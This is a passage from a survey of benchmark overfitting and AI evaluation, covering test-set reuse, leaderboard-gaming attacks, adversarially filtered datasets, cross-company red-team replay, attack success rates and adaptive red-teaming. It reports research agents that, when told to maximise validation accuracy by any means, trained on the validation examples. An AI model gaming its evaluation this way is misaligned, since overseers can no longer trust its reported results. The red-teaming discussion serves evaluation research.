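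That correlation has to be measured on the published score. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 for results on individual items, with two benchmarks combined, but only 0.46 for the models' average scores. The average gave both benchmarks equal weight, so the smaller one, with 1,319 items against 14,042, contributed 91% of the score's variance. Luck can therefore make a large difference to scores on a small test, even when a developer's models agree on most items.

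Yang and Chen also checked 394 score gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with freely available weights. Before any correction for hidden selection, 391 of the gaps were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. The preserved rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 come from models with a wide range of accuracy, so they provide little evidence that rankings hold between models with such similar scores.

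Another explanation is that some tests have many possible answers to each question. Reversing a bad guesser's answers, as in the majority-vote attack, works only on a yes-or-no test. With 1,000 classes, knowing that one answer is wrong still leaves 999 others. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in 2019 that more classes reduce the bias an attacker can create. The number of classes may have limited overfitting on ImageNet, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues found a similar lack of overfitting in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for yes-or-no predictions.

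### Research agents with little feedback and short instructions

Two further explanations concern how much information about the test items ends up in the model. One is that developers respond only to clear gains over their previous best, much as the Ladder would make them do. The other is that a successful method can usually be described briefly, for example by a type of network and a few settings, and this description is too short to include details about individual test items.

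In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested both ideas on AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents worked on eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling. An agent called the explorer edited training code, trained models and received a validation score for each one, for up to several hundred rounds. It never saw a separate set of held-out items. On all eight datasets, the explorer's validation and held-out scores stayed close.

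Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. With an empty summary, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

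In a separate test of the clear-gains explanation, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, its held-out performance matched or slightly exceeded that of an explorer given full scores. The agents evidently didn't need precise scores to make progress.

When feedback is restricted in this way, the theory gives a useful bound on the error. The first seven records could be spread among 50 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation items, a union bound over all of them limits the error to 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for the five classification datasets lowers the bound to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the number of records. The actual gaps were at most 1.9 points.

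The guarantee for short summaries is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the formula for 32-token summaries allows an error of 19 points, so the case for them rests mainly on the experiment. Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model might have memorized parts of a well-known dataset during training, which would bypass both restrictions.

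The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. Many explorers responded by training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

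Fresh agents given 128-token summaries fell clearly short of the explorer at all 38 of these records, but at only 6 of the other 64. The experiment changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the data together, so it doesn't show how much overfitting access alone would cause. It does show that the same agents can go from almost no overfitting to a great deal when the conditions change.

### Tuning directly on the test set

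In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score, which breaks a basic textbook rule. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. In each run, the researchers trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings. They picked one combination by its validation score and another by its test score, then compared the test scores of the two. They did 30 runs for each of eight model types on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all.

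| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, by type of model | Runs in which the gain was zero |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20% |
| MNIST-1D (simple artificial signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 26% |

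When the gain was zero, the same combination of settings had nearly always scored best on both the validation set and the test set. The gains were largest on RTE, where each test set had only about 509 items. But in most cases the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the eight model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on MRPC and CoLA one adjacent pair swapped places.

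Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it. If only some researchers do it, the ranking of models can change. On MRPC, the model DeBERTa beats the model RoBERTa when researchers tune both in the same way, but RoBERTa tuned on the test set scores 87.1%, ahead of the 86.2% for DeBERTa tuned on the validation set.

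The experiment is also a mild test of reuse, because the researchers tried only 30 combinations of settings and drew them all at random, so no earlier score influenced a later choice. They note that their figures describe a single search, not the effect of many groups reusing the same test set over the years.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder works because a single score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. But language models are compared on many tasks, as well as on cost and safety, and the best model for one user may not be the best for another. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask whether the Ladder's protection against overfitting still holds when there are many ways to be best.

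In their setting, a benchmark has d criteria, and each model has a profile of d error rates. A user chooses how much weight to give each criterion, and the leaderboard reports only the best weighted error rate so far. Developers and users can choose each new model and weighting in the light of earlier reports. For k submissions and a fixed level of accuracy, they prove that the required size of the test set is

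- of order log k if the number of criteria is fixed, and
- of order √k if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k.

Between these cases, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The difference is large when there are many submissions, since increasing their number, k, from a thousand to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

The proof depends on how many submissions can set a record. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second model beats the first if the criteria have equal weight, with a weighted error of 0.4 against 0.5. The third beats both if all the weight is on the second criterion. All three set a record under some weighting. With a single criterion and a required margin of 0.1, at most 11 submissions in a row can set a record. This maximum grows exponentially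 with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi use such a sequence to turn a leaderboard into a mechanism that answers arbitrary statistical queries:

1. The analyst prepares k profiles in advance, each of which beats all the earlier ones under its own weighting.
2. To ask a query, the analyst submits a model with the next profile, changed very slightly by an amount that depends on the query's answer. The change is too small to cost the model its lead.
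3. Because the model is the best under its weighting, the leaderboard has to report its error rate accurately. The analyst subtracts the known profile and recovers the answer to the query.

A leaderboard that stays accurate under every weighting can therefore be used to answer k adaptive queries, which is known to require a test set of order √k. The same size is required even if the leaderboard names only the winner. A version of the Ladder for many criteria, with added noise, has been shown to need little more data than this minimum when the number of criteria is fixed. A leaderboard can also reduce the required size by letting users compare models on only one criterion at a time. The required size then reaches the √k scale only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

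The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't show whether five or ten criteria are enough to cause trouble. The paper tests this by attacking four language-model benchmarks using archived results. Each submission was a router, which sends every prompt to one of two existing models according to a random rule. The attacker submitted thousands of routers and used the majority-vote attack to combine the rules that the feedback favoured into a final router.

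They compared two kinds of feedback. *Single-score feedback* released a router's overall score only if it set a new record. *Profile feedback* released a router's scores on every task, unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one. They repeated each attack on 250 random splits of the items into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part.

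| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Gap, profile feedback | Gap, single score | False winners, profile feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
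| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

The gap is the largest difference during an attack between the published best score and the best score on the held-out items. The table gives its 90th percentile over the 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out items. No final router ranked first on the held-out items.

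Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. On HELM Lite, single-score feedback released a random router in fewer than 1% of trials, so the attacker learned almost nothing, yet the gap was still 2.0 points. The increase in the gap from single-score to profile feedback, which ranges from 2.5 to 8.5 points, better measures what the extra information adds. Requiring a clear improvement helps only partly. On HELM Capabilities, when a submission had to improve on earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting, false winners still appeared in 67% of trials with profile feedback, compared with 8% with a single score.

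These attacks are deliberate. Real developers don't submit 32,000 random routers, and the researchers chose each pair of models so that switching between them would be useful. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness, and say that similarity between real models may still protect a benchmark. Their result does limit the clear-gains explanation, because responding only to clear gains protects a benchmark well when there is one score to improve, but much less when a developer tracks a dozen scores.

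### Small suites that developers can read

A suite of found failures lacks several features that kept overfitting mild on these benchmarks. For example, it is often small. Suppose a developer has 30 equally good versions of a model, each version fails about half the suite, and any two agree on 85% of the items. Picking the version with the lowest failure rate would make it look better than it is by about 0.6 points on 10,000 items and about 4 points on 200. This is the effect of a single choice, before the developer uses any result to decide what to try next. The Ladder may not help at this size, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in it that leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

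The developer may also read every transcript, whereas Kaggle competitors never saw the correct answers and the explorers in the ordinary experiments never saw the validation examples. A developer who reads 200 failed conversations knows each prompt, what the model did wrong and usually what it should have done. Having many possible answers then gives no protection against overfitting. The developer can add an instruction for each failure or train on the failures, and a list of 200 separate repairs is not a short description. The closest comparison is the experiment where agents could read the validation examples, although those agents had instructions to exploit them.

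A developer could check such repairs with the summary test from Bertran and colleagues. If another developer who has never seen the suite can reproduce the improvement from a summary of a sentence or two, the repair is more likely to work on new prompts. Bertran and colleagues tested this on methods for training models, so nobody yet knows how well it would detect repairs that fit only the suite.

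## Experiments with test sets filtered or written against one model

The studies of test-set reuse kept the items fixed and compared models. Researchers can instead measure how much the source model matters by building several versions of one test, each with a different source model, and giving every version to the same models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using models that are now long out of date. They built their tests with an automatic filter called AFLite.

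### How AFLite chooses items

In natural language inference, a model reads two statements and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task. They showed it only the second statement of each pair, and it still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. The people who wrote the items had left clues in their wording, so a high score on SNLI doesn't prove that a model can do the task.

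AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense puzzles, removes items with such clues without anyone having to say what the clues are. It works in five steps:

1. Train one model, the adversary, on a small part of the data, then discard that part. For the WinoGrande puzzles, this used up 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. Run the adversary on every remaining item and save its internal representation, a list of numbers that encodes the item.
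3. Split the items at random. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the correct answers from the saved numbers, and test it on the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of the classifiers tested on it that got it right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they reach a set threshold, and go back to step 3. Stop when few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

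For example, if 45 of the 50 classifiers tested on an item answer correctly, the item scores 0.9 and can be removed under a threshold of 0.75. The classifiers are weak, so they succeed only if the adversary's representation already makes the answer easy to extract. The surviving items are those this adversary represents poorly, so the adversary is the source model of the filtered set.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three adversaries: ESIM, an older type of network; BERT, a language model from 2018; and RoBERTa. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three models and of people on each version.

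| | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. However, changing the adversary from BERT to RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM's by 2.3, as we would expect if the filter hurts its own source model most. The comparison can't establish this, because the weaker models were already closer to chance and their scores had less room to fall. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data, so the models in different columns were trained on different data.

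### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that only the test items would differ. In their version, the classifiers learn only from training items, and each round then applies the same classifiers and threshold to a separate set of test items. The models under test train on the unfiltered training data.

They used 18 pretrained language models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They used each model in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 on every filtered test set. The four datasets were SNLI and MNLI, which cover natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense. In total, there were 1,296 combinations of adversary, tested model and dataset. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

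Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The effect was smaller on the commonsense datasets, where most models still scored far above chance.

Unlike the other models, the weakest scored slightly higher on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary removes the items where these rules work and keeps those where they fail, so other weak models do worse than chance on what is left. A strong adversary answers some of these remaining items correctly and removes them. If this explanation is correct, filtering lowers the scores of both the adversary and models that resemble it.

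The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Much of this change is probably noise. With strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on these datasets, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbouring models. If 1,000 items remain after filtering, the difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, assuming their errors are independent. Even before filtering, the top four models on MNLI were within 0.6 points. On the commonsense datasets, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

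Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when it was evaluated on the test set filtered with its own pretrained version. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would move high-ranked models down and low-ranked models up.

The adversary and the tested model were also trained separately. Both started from the same pretrained model, but the adversary was trained on only a small part of the training data. Errors peculiar to one training run would mostly not carry over to the other, so the penalty must come largely from weaknesses that both models inherited from pretraining. A new model fine-tuned from the same base would probably share part of the disadvantage.

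Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's own score. They also found that the filter tends to select items on which human annotators disagree, so some of the added difficulty may come from problems with the answer key. In a workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, which rewords existing items to mislead a model. This method also made tests harder and left the rankings sensitive to the choice of adversary.

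### Test sets that people wrote against a model

Whereas AFLite can only select from existing items, in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new inference items against a model. A writer saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement to fit. The writer saw the model's prediction immediately and kept trying until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten later). The test set contains only items that the model got wrong and for which at least two people agreed on the correct answer.

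Adversarial NLI collected its data in three rounds. The first round targeted BERT, and the second and third targeted groups of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds. Each round's models had also trained on the data from earlier rounds. Confirmed model errors fell from 18% of the statements written in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

The cleanest comparison is between BERT and RoBERTa when both were trained only on SNLI and MNLI. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

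| | MNLI | Round 1 (aimed at BERT) | Round 2 (aimed at RoBERTa) | Round 3 (aimed at RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the ordinary test and much higher on the round aimed at BERT, but it scores lower than BERT on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The gap in round 3 is well beyond sampling error, while the gap in round 2 could be chance. More training didn't remove RoBERTa's disadvantage on these rounds. When RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, were also trained on all the ANLI data, XLNet scored higher in rounds 2 and 3, although RoBERTa still scored higher on MNLI.

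RoBERTa's below-chance scores also suggest that the writers found more than errors specific to one training run. In rounds 2 and 3, a writer only had to fool one randomly chosen model from the group, but the group as a whole got about 80% of the resulting items wrong. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses of that class of model.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, built a similar test for reading comprehension, known as AdversarialQA. Writers asked questions about a passage and succeeded when the model's answer overlapped too little with their own. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models under the same instructions. The writers succeeded 59% of the time against BiDAF, an older network, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. The models that were fooled less often also score higher on the standard test for the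 task. Questions aimed at stronger models were also harder for people, whose score fell from 78.5 to 73.7 out of 100.

When Phang and colleagues tested their own models on both collections, they found the written sets harder for every model, and harder still when the writers had worked against a stronger model. Most models scored at chance on the second and third rounds of ANLI. Only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

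These results agree with the filtering experiment, but only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both adversaries for the written sets and models under test. Two adversaries are too few to show how large the penalty usually is or whether it grows with the adversary's strength. Neither was among the strongest of the 18 models, and the strongest models had distorted the rankings most in the filtering experiment. In ANLI, the passages and the training data also changed between rounds, so the adversary was not the only difference. Adding adversaries is expensive because each needs its own writers, and Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on three.

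### The case for moving targets

The people who built these datasets wanted tests that would stay difficult. Models had reached top scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year of its release, yet they still failed on simple examples. Nie and colleagues proposed a "moving post", in which writers attack the new model and add a round whenever a model catches up. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this into *Dynabench*, a public platform where anyone could try to fool current models. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average for a system people depend on, and that a model's error rate against human writers is a useful measure of progress.

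Training results support the claim that writers find real weaknesses. In the first round of ANLI, 38% of the items that fooled the model involved numbers or quantities. Adding the ANLI data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a numerical reasoning test built by other researchers from 62% to 81%. Training on meaningless quirks would not have produced this gain. However, accuracy on a similar test of negation hardly changed.

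In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that the old tests had stopped working but reject this remedy. They argue that a test set made of one model's failures rewards other models for being "different without being better". A new model can score well by making fewer errors than the adversary, the model used to build the set, or just by making different errors, which the set doesn't test for. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's pretraining data, so that the new model shares fewer of its mistakes. BERT's lead over RoBERTa in the third round of ANLI is an example of this effect, although nobody had tried to exploit it.

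They also object that keeping only the examples the adversary fails drops every skill it has already mastered, even if the task depends on that skill. A later model could lose one of those skills without any effect on its score.

A new round partly addresses this problem, because a model that is merely different from the last target becomes the next target, and writers can look for its own errors. Kiela and colleagues also advise keeping every earlier round, along with good ordinary tests, to detect when models lose skills. But neither step makes a single round's scores fair to the model it targeted.

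Bowman and Dahl prefer larger and more carefully checked ordinary tests, but they see a place for occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. The success rates of 59%, 47% and 44% in AdversarialQA are that kind of measurement, since separate writers worked against each model under the same rules.

### Several adversaries and human answers

Kiela and colleagues suggest using many models at once, preferably with different designs, to reduce the dependence on any one of them. The models have to differ in more than their random seeds, which were all that varied within ANLI's RoBERTa group and didn't protect RoBERTa. Dynabench's next round of inference items used two models with different architectures.

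*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, used four models from different companies to screen 2,200 generated questions. It kept the 1,013 that at most two of the models got right, and people then reviewed them. Exactly two models were right on 610 of these. A rule like this spreads the disadvantage over the screening models, but a fifth model that wasn't used for screening may still have an advantage over all four. Humanity's Last Exam had a stricter rule, under which every screening model had to fail an exact-answer question, but this too leaves models not used in screening with that advantage. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee anything about models that don't exist yet.

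Another response is to judge items by how people do on them. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) propose AdvScore, which rates a question highly if skilled people can answer it and models can't. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ)).

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when skill equals difficulty. After fitting these values to real answers, Sung and colleagues compute

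AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

The margin μ is the chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do. The bonus κ, between 0 and 1, is larger for questions that reveal more about skill. The penalty δ measures disagreement among the best human players, which may mean the question is ambiguous.

They applied it to four sets of questions, using 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models.

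| Dataset | Margin μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A negative AdvScore means that models do better than people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since the models of 2022, and the score of TrickMe, which scored highest with the models of 2020, has fallen sharply. AdvScore can therefore show when a set has stopped being hard for models in general. The method needs many human answers, however, and the set with the highest score is one of 182 questions that Sung and colleagues built themselves with expert writers and editors.

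AdvScore doesn't measure whether a set is unfair to its source model. The margin compares people with skilled models as a group, so a set could score well even if one of those models failed far more often than expected from its ability. Detecting this unfairness requires an experiment that changes the source model.

### The search for a modern repeat

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full experiment on current language models, with each model serving as the adversary in turn, but newer studies test parts of it. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) found that rewording questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, can lower one model's score much more than others' and change the rankings.

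Filtering can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by removing those that were too easy or barely needed the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The gap between the top five and bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points, whereas the strong filters on MNLI had pushed all the scores close to chance. This fits the view that much of the change in ranking on MNLI was noise. It doesn't test whether filtering penalizes the source model, because MMGist compares one filtered set with the original pool and doesn't vary the filtering model.

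*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) is the closest modern study. It used one model to filter a test set and tested 18 others. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question in eight random orders, and removed any item it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku's accuracy without the question was 20%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 still got 52% right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49%. Most of the other models scored little higher than their tendency to favour certain answer positions would explain.

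The filter removed items with clues that other models could also use. On a sample of the removed items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without the question. The filter also tended to lower scores more for models whose guesses resembled Haiku's, as one would expect from the results of Phang and colleagues. The correlation was 0.58 among the 11 models whose guesses depended on the options, but this is weak evidence because there were so few models.

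When the models were shown the question, Haiku ranked fourth of 13 on a sample of the removed items and fifth on a sample of the kept items, so the filter had little visible effect on its rank. But this is a weaker test of the source-model penalty than the 2021 test, because Ovcharov selected items by how well Haiku guessed without the question, not by whether it failed the full item.

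## Reusing one model's failures to compare different models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. One of its test sets checks whether a model follows a developer's instructions when a user pushes it to break them. Human red-teamers had found the user's messages while working with specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those messages exactly to the other models. This is *static replay*, which means running a test suite found on one model, unchanged, on another.

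Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored slightly higher than o3, and the other OpenAI models were further behind. OpenAI called this "expected" because the examples targeted its own models, but cautioned that other models might have weaknesses the set didn't test. It added that the result agreed with its other tests of the same skill, but those tests offer only weak support. In one, where a model has to guard a password, all three models had perfect scores. In the other, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3.

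Replaying whole conversations may give the other models a further advantage. A red-teamer writes each message in response to the model's previous reply. If another model replies differently, the next message may no longer fit the conversation, making the attack less effective even against a model with the same weakness. OpenAI describes the source models only as "specific models and versions", so o3 may have been one of them or only related to one.

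Anthropic relied more on fresh conversations. According to a summary of its parallel report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and an investigator agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. The investigator started afresh with every model, so each model got its own search. Anthropic also used fictional scenarios that its researchers had built by hand.

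In Anthropic's tests, o3 looked better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini looked worse than the Claude models on several, especially cooperation with misuse. So each company had at least one set of tests on which the other company's model did better than its own. This could happen if each company's tests fitted its own models' weaknesses, but o3 and o4-mini did better than the Claude models on OpenAI's jailbreaking tests, so the pattern isn't consistent.

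Anthropic's fresh searches also had problems. Claude models summarised and scored much of the output. Most of the tests used a text-based setup that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. VentureBeat also quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

### Measuring transfer

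*Transfer* is the degree to which one model's failures are also failures for another. To measure it, we can compare how much the selection of items raised each model's failure rate:

transfer = (second model's suite failure rate − its population failure rate) / (source model's rerun rate − its population failure rate)

A value of 0 means the suite is no harder for the second model than ordinary items are, and a value of 1 means the selection raised both models' failure rates by the same amount.

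In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, the source model failed 26% of the suite on a rerun, the second model failed 14%, and both had a population failure rate of 1.98%. Transfer is therefore 0.49, which is close to the fraction of weak prompts the two models share, one half. It is 0.49 under all four search rules in that example, although the second model's suite failure rate ranged from 8% to 25%. When the evaluator tries every prompt in a random pool once, transfer equals Cov(q, r) / Var(q), where q is the source model's chance of failing on a prompt and r is the second model's. This is the slope of the line that best predicts r from q.

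The second model's suite failure rate needs to be compared with its population failure rate. Suppose a third model also fails 14% of the suite, but fails 14% of ordinary items too. The items that were especially hard for the source model are then no harder for the third model than ordinary items. A report that gave only the two suite failure rates would not show how the second and third models differ.

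The baseline also has to come from unselected items of the same kind. If a language model wrote the suite, the baseline should be questions it wrote before seeing any of the source model's answers. An evaluator who used a public benchmark instead could not separate transfer from any difference in difficulty between the language model's questions and the benchmark's.

### Evidence from task elicitation

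Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built suites for several source models. A language model called the profiler read questions that a source model had answered, along with the model's reasoning and whether each answer was right. The profiler then proposed a weakness and wrote new questions to test for it. The researchers kept the questions that the source model got wrong, grouped them under descriptions of the weaknesses, and gave the questions to other models.

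They found evidence that failures transfer between models in all six areas they studied: legal reasoning, forecasting, truthfulness, jailbreaking, cyberbullying and judging politeness. Other models often failed the legal questions too. In general, weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, also failed questions aimed at strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The exception was o1-mini on forecasting. It did well on standard benchmarks, yet the questions aimed at it were easier than those aimed at much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suggest that o1-mini is a poor forecaster. If so, the profiler could make it fail with easy questions that would have given better forecasters little trouble.

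These results probably overstate transfer as defined above, because Brown and colleagues measured it by the second model's error rate alone. A weaker model makes more mistakes on any set of questions, so it would fail many of those aimed at a stronger model even if the two shared no special weaknesses. Each run also produced only about 50 questions, so an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers describe the question sets as limited and noisy.

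Their published list of weaknesses could mislead a reader in the opposite direction. They ranked the weaknesses by how far the models' results departed from the usual order of ability, so a weakness that troubled only the weaker models ranked low, while o3-mini's tendency to accept a false claim after the text had repeated it ranked high. A reader who looked only at the top of the list would think models have less in common than they do.

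### When attack success rates are comparable

Red-teamers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a population quantity, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among all similar patients. To define that quantity, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the attack conditions, including what the attacker knows and can do.

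They argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if the rates meet two requirements. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the population quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another makes no sense, however many patients take part. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity. Confidence intervals can't show that either requirement is met, because they describe sampling error and not bias.

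Static replay can fail the first requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which are developed on the model they target, from transfer attacks, which are developed on a different model. When an evaluator replays a suite, the source model faces direct attacks and every other model faces transfer attacks. OpenAI describes a comparison between models as a test of how they perform "under equivalent conditions". Sending every model the same prompts doesn't achieve this if the prompts were chosen based on one model's answers.

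Leaving out the source model makes a comparison more coherent, because all the remaining models face transfer attacks. But the comparison can still put close relatives of the source model at a disadvantage, since they are likely to share more of its weaknesses than models from other developers do.

The comparison also depends on the number of tries per prompt. Suppose one model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing on each try, whatever the prompt. With one try per prompt, both have an attack success rate of 10%. If the attacker gets 20 tries per prompt and needs only one to succeed, the first model's rate is still 10% but the second's is 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing a single model's settings can produce a similar contrast. On 100 harmful requests, changing the temperature greatly changed how the single-try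 success rate varied between requests, but had little effect on the average rate except at the highest temperatures.

Grading errors can bias a comparison between models even when all of them get the same questions and the same grader. In one of OpenAI's jailbreaking tests, which gave every model about 20 variations of each of 60 questions, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI attributed most of this gap to its automatic grader, which made more mistakes on the Claude models' answers.

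### Searching each model separately

Searching for failures separately in each model makes the attacks direct for every model. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, did this for seven current models, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro judging the answers. Each of the seven models got 1,000 tests in each of two groups of text-based risks and 3,200 in a group that involved simulated tools.

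CART first tests every risk category once, then uses Thompson sampling to choose the category for most later tests. For each category, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where f is the number of failures in n tests, and it tests the category with the highest draw. A category with three failures in four tests has an average draw of 0.67, while an untested one has an average of 0.5. The search therefore favours known weaknesses but keeps returning to categories with few tests.

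For comparison, the researchers gave each target the fixed prompts from which the search had started and scored the answers with the same judge. These prompts came from public benchmarks and collections of cases, not from one source model's failures, so the comparison measures what the search adds, not transfer between models. Every target that had a baseline failed more often under the search than on the fixed prompts. For GLM-5.2, the failure rate on a mixture of three harm benchmarks was 15.07 percentage points higher. On the tests with tools, the fixed prompts produced almost no failures, while the search produced many in every model.

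The search also changed which models looked weakest. The table shows average risk scores on the same harm benchmarks for two of the abilities tested. Scores run from 0 to 5, and higher scores mean more serious or more frequent failures.

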